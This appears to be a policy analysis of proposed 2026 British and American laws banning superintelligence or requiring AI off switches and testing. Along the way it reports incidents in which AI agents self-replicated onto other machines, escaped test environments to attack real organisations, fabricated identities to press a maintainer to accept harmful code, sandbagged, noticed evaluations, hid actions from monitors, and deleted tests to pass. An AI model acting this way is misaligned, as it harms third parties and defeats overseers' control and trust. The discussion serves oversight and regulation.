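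In May 2026, agents tested by the American group Palisade Research broke into other computers, installed working copies of AI models there and used the copies to continue the attack, according to Euronews (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81%, but it was copying a Qwen model, so a law against systems that copy *themselves* would not cover what it did. The IDAIS wording, which extends to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, might cover it if Qwen were capable enough. The target machines were deliberately vulnerable. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control on its own.

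There was much less evidence of a tendency to replicate. In tests of models released up to October 2025, AISI found no sign that any had spontaneously tried to copy itself. Whether a statute bans the ability or the act therefore matters a great deal. A ban on the ability to self-replicate might have outlawed Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on the day it took effect, although millions of developers were already using them, while a ban on actual unauthorised copying would have left both models legal.

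Hacking ability raises the same problem more sharply, because defenders want it too. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three out of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The institute cautioned that this does not show how a model would perform against a company actively defending itself. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Anthropic offers a later version, Mythos 5, by invitation only, through a programme for defensive security work. A ban on the ability would end that programme along with any criminal use.

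### How much do a thousand clean tests prove?

A law could require proof, before release, that a system will not cross a red line. The obvious method is to run the system many times and count the breaches. Suppose a developer runs n tests and sees none. If the chance of a breach is p, and the runs are independent and representative of real use, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the breach rate of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

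After 1,000 runs without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is 0.3%, or about 3,000 breaches in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that.

Rates of this size do occur. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected the kind of concealment described above in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for its later model GPT-6 Astra. If a behaviour has a 0.27% chance of appearing in each run, a tester who does 1,000 independent runs has about a 1 in 15 chance of never seeing it.

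A developer would need about three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one breach in a million. If each run took an hour, a thousand machines could finish in about four months. That is expensive, but a frontier developer could afford it. Making the runs independent and representative is much harder.

OpenAI has found that models in training used one of its internal systems to pass notes between runs that should have been independent, and that agents used those notes to improve their answers. A hundred runs that share notes this way may provide little more evidence than a single run.

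Representative testing is difficult because some users will search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and once somebody has found one, others can repeat it. Developers can learn little about this risk from a random sample of ordinary requests. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* therefore argues that statistical error bounds are insufficient and that systems should behave properly for essentially all human inputs.

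The calculation fails if a model can recognise a test, because any number of good results would show only how it behaves when it detects one. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own evaluations for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no case in which a model's written reasoning revealed an intention to underperform. In a few cases, however, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. Models can also sandbag when researchers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI acknowledges that its own monitor could be missing some cases.

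A model can also behave worse when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation to find out why. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

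This makes "the model thought it was only a test" a weak defence for a developer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A court would be wise to do the same, because a model's written reasoning may not reliably show why it acted.

### Should developers have to prove that a system is safe?

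Stuart Russell proposes that AI developers should have to show before release that a system will stay within the red lines, whereas in a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove that the defendant broke the law. Developers who failed to show this could not release the system. The World Economic Forum paper, to which Russell contributed, calls for high-confidence guarantees like those expected in aviation and nuclear energy. A developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper describes formal proof as the gold standard for software. IDAIS also puts the burden of proof on developers, but would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations" as well as quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs.

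This makes practical sense because the developer has the training records, the test results and the staff who understand them, while a prosecutor starts with almost nothing. The proposal also deals with harm that no later punishment could undo.

The main objection is that no current method could meet the burden of proof, and supporters largely concede the point. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that developers probably cannot prove that today's large language models will respect a red line, because the models are too opaque for anyone to trace reliably why they produce a given output. The post adds that a successful analysis would probably show that the models do cross the line, because they learn by imitating people, who do not always behave safely.

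According to the post, the standard should depend on what humanity needs for its protection, whether or not developers can meet it. The post compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure before starting a reactor, even if it does not yet know how to design one that safe. But nuclear engineers can work from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has a comparable method for the weights of a language model. If a legislature demanded this level of proof today, it would stop the release of every new large language model, including one intended only for sorting invoices. Some supporters may accept that result, but they would then be asking for a very broad prohibition, and legislators should debate it as one.

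A legislature could require the developer to prove only that the system's surroundings would contain a breach, for example because the agent has no route to the internet or because someone would notice and stop it within minutes. Engineers know how to test such safeguards, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened because they failed.

### How the breaches of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an environment built to test their hacking skills and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq (2026) lists this among the incidents that preceded Sobel's bill. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage in August. Senator Sanders's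 office gives a longer delay of nearly two weeks, perhaps because it counts from an earlier stage of the escape.

Much of the fault lay in the models' behaviour, since they broke out of the test environment themselves, although a stronger environment would have contained them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

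OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations, and it later disclosed a fourth incident. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the evaluations went back to April, so a breach could have gone unnoticed for about three months. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. Anthropic explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

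These incidents were mostly the fault of the test set-up. If testers tell a model that its target is simulated, the model is doing what they asked when it attacks, at least until it finds good evidence that the target is real. In a similar case, during a test OpenAI ran with the security firm Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website after another misconfiguration, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

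Anthropic looked for further cases by scanning its transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. It is reassuring that the method caught the known cases, but an Anthropic model was reviewing the conduct of Anthropic models, so a court would probably want someone outside the company to repeat the review.

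AISI discovered its own incident more quickly. A passage from the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), shows that the activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of the institute's 122 runs with seven models, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mint reports that AISI catalogued 19 such actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and almost all the rest by Mythos 5.

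In the worst of the 19, an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software. It made up several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm and has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after ten would have had a better than 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But the risk differed greatly between models, so a tester who tried only the lower-risk ones could have done many more runs and still seen nothing wrong.

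Both the set-up and the model were at fault. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, but it also treats the model's failure to stay within its limits as a separate contributing cause. A court could likewise ask separately whether the system crossed the line and whether the people running it had taken proper care.

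Reporting a breach to the authorities can take longer than finding it. An incident at the online portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, occurred on 18 June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until 10 September, 12 weeks later. A ban on certain AI behaviours would allow similar delays unless it set a deadline for reporting breaches.

OpenAI published six further reports on 16 September, with a new framework for disclosing such cases sooner. According to dates given by Mediafax, OpenAI took ten days to discover one of the incidents and 22 days to discover another. Many more cases will probably emerge. Mother Jones, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails. The companies set up internal safety tests to bring out this behaviour, so the number is a poor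 guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. Most of the results are not public, though none of the incidents is known to have caused tangible harm.

For now, a prosecutor would depend heavily on records that the developer keeps and chooses to hand over. Participants at The Future Society's meeting suggested requiring the firms that supply computing power to keep logs, which would give investigators a second source.

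A statute would also need a rule for testing, since the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's all happened during evaluations. If the law always held the operator responsible, AISI, a British government institute, would have been an offender, and testers would have a reason to avoid experiments that reveal dangerous behaviour. Exempting all testing would have excused all of these breaches. A narrower exemption could protect testers only while their agents stay within systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

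## How would the proposed laws ban or shut down AI that escapes human control?

None of the main bills before the British Parliament and the US Congress appears to make an AI system's escape a crime in itself. Two would ban certain systems to prevent anyone from building AI that people could not control. A third would require developers to submit their models to government testing, and a fourth would require them to keep a working off switch. Only the two bans contain red lines, because a developer that complied with the other two bills could still build any system it wanted.

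### Britain's ban on superintelligence and its precursors

The draft that ControlAI wrote before Sobel introduced his bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate it intentionally. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show a substantial risk that the work could produce a superintelligence or help someone else produce one. The prosecutor would also have to show that the accused ignored that risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. The version now before Parliament may differ in detail from this draft.

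A court would struggle to judge the risk of building something nobody has built, so the draft relies heavily on "precursors", which are signs of a superintelligence or steps towards one. A precursor resource is a measurable input, most importantly computing power. A precursor skill is an ability that suggests an AI system is approaching superintelligence. A precursor accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible if achieved.

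The rules on resources resemble the ones that make banks watch for money laundering. The home secretary would designate large suppliers of computing power, and each would have to record who its customers are, how much computing power they use and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law. But a record of heavy use would not show what the customer had trained.

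The home secretary would have to list four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, obtaining enough money to buy infrastructure or services, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", which includes cases where a person merely carries out the system's instructions.

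If a developer's work is materially connected with a "material improvement" in one of these skills, the court must presume that the work created a substantial risk of superintelligence. If a company trains a new general-purpose model that is better at programming than its last one, and therefore better at breaking into computers, the prosecutor does not have to show that the model is near superintelligence. The court presumes the risk unless the company can rebut it, and the case then depends on whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. Most new frontier models are probably better at hacking than the ones they replace, so the presumption could apply to the whole industry's main products.

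The home secretary would also prescribe precautions. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding a model for behaviour that builds a precursor skill, and manage other abilities that could carry over into such a skill. Ignoring these rules without a reasonable excuse would be an offence. It could also be enough to prove recklessness, if the breach is connected with the risk and nobody produces evidence to the contrary. The rule on abilities that carry over could apply widely, since skill at programming helps with hacking. But the home secretary would have to explain to Parliament why each precaution was needed, and review that explanation at least every six months. The draft's penalty clause for this offence cites the wrong subsection, so read literally, it sets no fine for ignoring the precautions. ControlAI may have corrected the error before the bill reached Parliament.

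The offence of intentional development could catch people whom the drafters probably did not have in mind, because work "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. Suppose a British security firm trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses they can repair. The firm is deliberately making the model better at getting into systems without authorisation. Its directors could therefore face life imprisonment, and the benefits of the work would be no defence. An individual can escape liability by proving that she did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who knows what the model is for cannot prove that. A judge might read the words more narrowly, but it would be safer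 for Parliament to exempt authorised security work.

The draft lists one precursor accelerant, automated AI research, and makes pursuing it a crime even if prosecutors cannot show any risk of superintelligence. The maximum penalties are the same as for building a superintelligence. A company commits the offence if it sets out to have AI systems do a substantial part of its AI research, and those systems choose or materially influence the aims or methods without a person approving them before each important stage. A company would probably be in breach if its agent spent a weekend designing and running its own training experiments and nobody checked them until Monday.

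When the draft defines precursor skills, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for research. A company could therefore stay within the law by having an engineer approve each stage, even if she had to review two hundred experiment plans in an afternoon. AI companies that already delegate research to their own systems could probably continue if employees signed off on enough of the work. Extending the rule to research would narrow this gap, though a court would then have to distinguish a real review from a perfunctory one, as it would in a dispute over an automated dismissal.

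An individual who builds, deploys or operates a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined up to £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. After a conviction, the court must also confiscate the models, data and equipment involved and normally order their destruction. Read literally, the requirement covers the chips, even if the company only rented them. The prohibitions also bind the government, so the armed forces and intelligence services could not build a superintelligence.

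These penalties would do little about a system that had already escaped, because its developer would not be operating it intentionally and might be the most anxious to stop it. The draft's emergency powers are more useful. If the home secretary reasonably believes that a precursor skill is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, the home secretary may order the system's developer or operator to stop using it, even if nobody has broken the law. The order lasts for up to six months, and the home secretary can renew it after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons. Anyone who disobeys could go to prison for two years. The draft provides no appeal, so a company that wanted to challenge an order would have to seek judicial review.

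Inspectors could test a company's system without letting the company watch, and could forbid it from keeping details of the test, presumably so that it could not train its next model to pass. Ministers would also have to set up a scheme to protect people who report accidents, if those people had taken prescribed measures beforehand. This protection would partly address the worry that a ban would discourage testing.

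### America's ban and pause

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would forbid more kinds of conduct. It would prohibit acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Someone who downloaded a stolen copy would therefore break the law even if they had no part in developing it.

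The sponsors have been inconsistent about systems that fall short of superintelligence but can resist their operators. When the bill was announced on 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said the ban would include systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, found in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, leaves such systems out of its description of the ban. Instead, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of the dangerous ability.

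This matters for ordinary software, such as an agent that manages a company's servers. The agent needs permission to stop other programs, which may include the program that monitors it. The company might have to scrap the agent if the law banned every system able to subvert a shutdown command, but could keep it and take away the permission if the department only supervised the removal of that ability.

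The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. The Standard reports that the bill would generally define this as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not already released.

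Stopping modification as well as training could make some systems less safe. Unless the law made an exception for repairs, a company that discovered its released chatbot was concealing mistakes could not retrain it, and would have to withdraw it or leave the fault in place. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving some of the department's posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and accepting weak rules.

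After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and a separate approval to deploy them. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Under this licensing system, the only remaining red line would be the permanent ban on superintelligence. Casar also says that the bill would "immediately halt" certain other capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Sobel's bill also targets automated research, but it forbids the activity rather than the capacity.

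Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation, its intellectual property and its legal existence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the "corporate death penalty" in the sponsors' summary means forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

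A company's models would still exist after the company was dissolved. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but somebody would also have to guard the company's ordinary models against theft and support the hospitals or banks that used them. The government might have to run part of the company for a while before closing it.

### Testing as a condition of release

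The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would not ban any class of AI system. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders bill's threshold. Before releasing such a system, its developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The department could demand the code, training data and model weights.

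The tests, some classified, would have to begin within 90 days of the bill becoming law. They would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", which broadly means an AI system hiding what it is trying to do. The bill's definition of a developer, as given on congress.wiki, includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, so a company probably could not avoid the tests by adapting someone else's model.

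As Biometric Update describes it, permission to release a model depends on complying with the programme rather than on doing well in the tests, so a model with alarming test results could apparently still go on sale. The results could persuade Congress to pass a stronger law, and the department would have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. A developer that refused to comply would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

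Testing before release would also miss accidents that happen inside a company, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have complied with a law that regulates deployment up to that point. Giving the government a model's weights also creates a smaller risk, because thieves would have one more place to steal them from.

The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would stop officials from quietly exempting a favoured company. But if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models would not have to be tested until Congress acted.

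### A compulsory off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to dealing with a system that is already misbehaving. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a version printed ten days before the bill was introduced, gives the main role to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the agency that protects American computer networks.

The bill would apply to a company that operates a covered system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A system is covered if its developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The department would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then annually. Under the current definitions, a laboratory could spend $5 billion training a model and have no duties under the bill as long as it had nothing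 on sale.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the model down altogether. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving an operation that depends on it to an earlier version. These measures would make it easier to intervene, because officials would have a strong reason to wait if their only option were to completely turn off a model that hospitals and power stations relied on.

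The department would have 90 days to make the rule requiring an off switch, but 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might have to install the switch before the department had explained what makes a good one.

The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act once a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
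- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by a system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is much wider than its name suggests. It includes a system that obtains its own weights without permission, but it also seems to include a programming agent that is told to make software pass its tests and deletes the tests instead. Any order would have to be proportionate, so the department could hardly shut down a model over a few deleted tests. But companies would have to report every covered incident they knew about within 15 days, and officials might have to search for the serious ones among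 thousands of trivial ones.

The same definitions may exclude the incidents that most alarmed legislators in 2026. The bill does not cover incidents that happen during "red-teaming", which it defines as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or during "other structured testing", which it does not define. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face took place during a structured test and so was not a covered incident. The department could reply that the test ended when the agents reached someone else's live systems. Congress could prevent this dispute by limiting the exemption to tests on computers whose owners have agreed to them.

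Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The secretary could not give an order until an incident had occurred, whereas the British draft would allow emergency directions based only on a reasonable belief that an AI is close to gaining a dangerous skill.

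Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, 25 days of disobedience could cost a full year's revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than obeying an order that threatened most of that income. The department could then ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which is probably the stronger threat because a judge can punish executives who defy it.

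### When copies run on other people's machines

An off switch works well if the company has the only copy of a model. Agents may be working on thousands of customers' computers, but each one depends on the company's servers to run the model, so the agents stop when the company stops the model there.

Suppose an AI agent obtains its own weights and installs them on forty rented servers in six countries. The secretary of homeland security orders the developer to shut the model down. The developer complies within an hour, and government auditors confirm it. The forty copies keep running because the order went to the developer, which doesn't own the servers.

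The order would still stop the agent from using the developer's machines to make more copies. It would also require the developer to preserve the weights and records of the model's actions, which could help investigators recognise copies elsewhere and find out how they got there.

Delay would make the search much harder. If every copy made one more each day, a single copy would become about 33,000 by the fifteenth day, when the developer's report to the department would be due. Nobody has seen an AI system spread like this, and AISI found that models struggled to keep access to new machines. But a deadline in hours would make more sense than one in days for an incident involving self-copying.

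Meta cannot turn off copies of Llama that run on other people's computers, and Alibaba cannot turn off such copies of Qwen. In Palisade Research's tests, Anthropic's Claude installed working copies of Qwen. A shutdown order to Anthropic could have stopped Claude but would have left those copies running.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an amendment that Sobel proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from more than ten MPs of different parties. It would let a minister order data centres in the United Kingdom to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. This could stop an escaped copy of an AI even if its developer was bankrupt, foreign or unknown. The emergency directions in Sobel's own draft bill could not easily do the same, because they apply to whoever developed or operates a system, and a data centre that unknowingly rents machines to an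 escaped agent is probably neither.

Shutting down a data centre would stop everything else running in it, which might include a hospital's records system or a bank's payments. The minister would need to know which buildings held the copies, and any copies abroad could soon replace those Britain had turned off. The customer records that Sobel's bill would require could narrow the search, but an agent that rented servers under a stolen identity would look like any other customer.

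Sobel's bill would also require ministers to plan for a superintelligence that appears anywhere in the world. The plans would cover the armed forces, the police, essential infrastructure and cooperation with allied governments, and ministers would have to test them in an exercise at least every six months. If a system had already spread across several countries, this preparation would probably be more useful than the power to give orders to its developer.

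### Where the bills stand

The four bills compare as follows. The entries for Sobel's bill follow ControlAI's draft.

| Bill | Act forbidden or required | Trigger | Enforcer | Penalty | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Forbids building, deploying or operating superintelligence, and automated AI research | Intent, or recklessness in development; emergency orders need only a security risk | Home secretary and criminal courts | Up to life in prison; for companies, the greater of £18 million and 10% of turnover | Introduced 8 September 2026; second reading listed for 13 November |
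| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Forbids superintelligence; pauses other advanced AI, then requires approval | For the pause, 10²⁵ training operations | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies | In committee in early November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US, H.R. 9917) | Requires an off switch and incident reports | For orders, a covered incident | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order, $2 million for other breaches | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
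| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US, S. 2938) | Forbids release without taking part in government tests | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | Referred to committee 29 September 2025 |

Sobel's bill would get its first full debate at its second reading, but the House of Commons considers most bills from individual members on Fridays, and many are never debated because time runs out. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue.

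Figueiredo reported on the day of the bill's introduction that the British government would not support it, but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, had suggested one reason ten months before the bill appeared. In her November 2025 answer on superintelligence, she said that Britain already regulated AI through a range of existing rules (Parallel Parliament). But those rules contain nothing like the bill's ban on developing superintelligence.

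The Sanders bill is unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans control and that has struggled to agree even on milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing of new models before their release, and Sanders and Casar want something close to such licensing after their pause. Congress can override an executive order by passing a law, but the president could veto it, and the sponsors would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

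## Would the wording of these laws catch AGI?

The American and British bans define superintelligence so differently that the same system could be illegal in one country and legal in the other, though Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, treats them as parts of one movement. The British draft never mentions AGI. Whether either ban would stop a company from building AGI depends on how the drafters describe the forbidden system. They can define it by comparison with humans, by the harm it could do, by the computation used to train it, or by abilities that suggest superintelligence is close.

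### Matching humans or exceeding them

When Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September 2026, they defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "a broad range" of fields or tasks. An AI that only equals people fits this definition, so the planned bill would have banned AGI too, despite its title. The definition also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, so a company could not have complied by switching off a few abilities before release.

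Three weeks later, the definition no longer included the word "match". The sponsors' release of 23 September, reposted by Orlando Advocate, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Standard and the Los Angeles Times also describe the introduced bill as covering AI that surpasses people. An AI exactly as good as a person at everything would therefore not meet this half of the definition.

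Nobody is likely to build such an AI, though, because AI abilities are very uneven. Suppose a court divides thinking into twenty domains. A system is far better than people in twelve of them, including mathematics and programming, about equal in four, and worse in four, such as remembering what it did last month. Many researchers would say those four weaknesses mean it is not yet AGI. But it exceeds people in most domains, so it would be an illegal superintelligence for some time before its developer fixed the weaknesses and produced an undoubted AGI. Dropping "match" probably matters less than replacing "a broad range" with "most", since a system can equal people at a broad range of tasks long before it beats them at most tasks.

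The wording also does not specify which humans AI should be compared with. Today's models outperform the average adult on law and chemistry questions, but they outperform the best specialists in far fewer fields. A court would have to decide, too, whether mathematics is one domain or several. Congress could settle both questions by listing the domains and setting a standard of comparison in the bill, or by directing the new department to do so.

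The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, S. 2938, has its own definition of superintelligence. According to Legisletter, the system must be able to operate on its own for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. Congress Docket summarises the second condition as "superhuman" performance, which a human-level AI would not meet. Under Legisletter's version, a human-level AI could meet that condition, but it would fail the first if it could only handle short tasks. The definition has little practical effect for now, because the bill would only have officials assess whether superintelligence is coming and propose what to do about it.

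### Ability to do harm

The second half of the American definition covers any AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". The British draft, by ControlAI, relies entirely on a test of this kind. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

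This fits the purpose of the law better than a comparison with humans, since Parliament has no obvious security reason to ban a good accountant. But it could miss AGI. Suppose a British company builds a system that can do any desk job as well as a competent adult. It drafts contracts, keeps accounts and learns new work from a manual. Most people would call that AGI. A competent adult usually cannot neutralise the police, however, and one copy of the system probably could not either, so the finished product would be legal. (The company might still have committed an offence while building it, under the rules on precursor skills.)

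A million copies of an AI system working together might be able to do what one could not. The draft doesn't specify whether they would count as one system or a million. This is a serious omission, given that more than a thousand OpenAI agents cooperated to break their restrictions in the summer of 2026.

The test could also catch a system that is far from AGI. The draft defines an "AI system" as anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, whether or not it is general. A program that can only break into networks would count as a superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security by disabling police communications.

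That program's legality would also depend on the police. If they fixed the weakness it exploits, it would no longer count as a superintelligence, even though its code had not changed. Its developer could not easily find out beforehand whether it counted, because testing it on live police systems without permission would itself be a crime.

### Why compute thresholds age

A compute threshold avoids these arguments because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. S. 2938 applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the pause in the Sanders bill applies to those trained with at least 10²⁵. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must then test the model and report serious incidents, though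 it can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also impose these duties on models trained with less computation that seem just as capable.

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The Llama 3.1 model that copied itself in the Fudan experiment had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Qwen model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took up to about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Both models fall below every threshold in these laws, even though they could replicate on request, which the IDAIS scientists want to forbid.

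Thresholds also catch less over time because developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, if a model needs C operations today and the threshold is T, developers can build an equally good model under the threshold after about 8 × log₂(C/T) months.

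If a model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations in January 2027, twice the threshold in S. 2938, an equally capable model would need only 10²⁶ eight months later, in September, and would no longer be covered. Reaching 10²⁵, the threshold in the Sanders bill, would take about 4.3 halvings, or 35 months, until the end of 2029. The fastest and slowest estimates give roughly 22 and 60 months. These estimates come from older models and the pace may have changed, but even the slowest would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years of the law passing.

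At the central estimate, officials would have to divide the threshold by about 2.8 every year to keep covering the same level of ability. The Sanders bill would let the secretary of its new department do this in the annual adjustment. S. 2938 would require officials to propose ways of accounting for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency", but the plan would not be due until 360 days after the law passed, and Congress would then have to act on it.

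The drawback of lowering the threshold is that the law covers more companies each time. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in money instead, at $100 million. As chips get cheaper, that sum buys more computation, so the effective threshold rises while developers need less computation.

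A second problem is that a model can become more capable after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they generally do better when they can use more computation on each question. That extra computation doesn't count towards a training threshold. The software around a model also affects what it can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. With the same training, it scored 99.9% when the software used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view.

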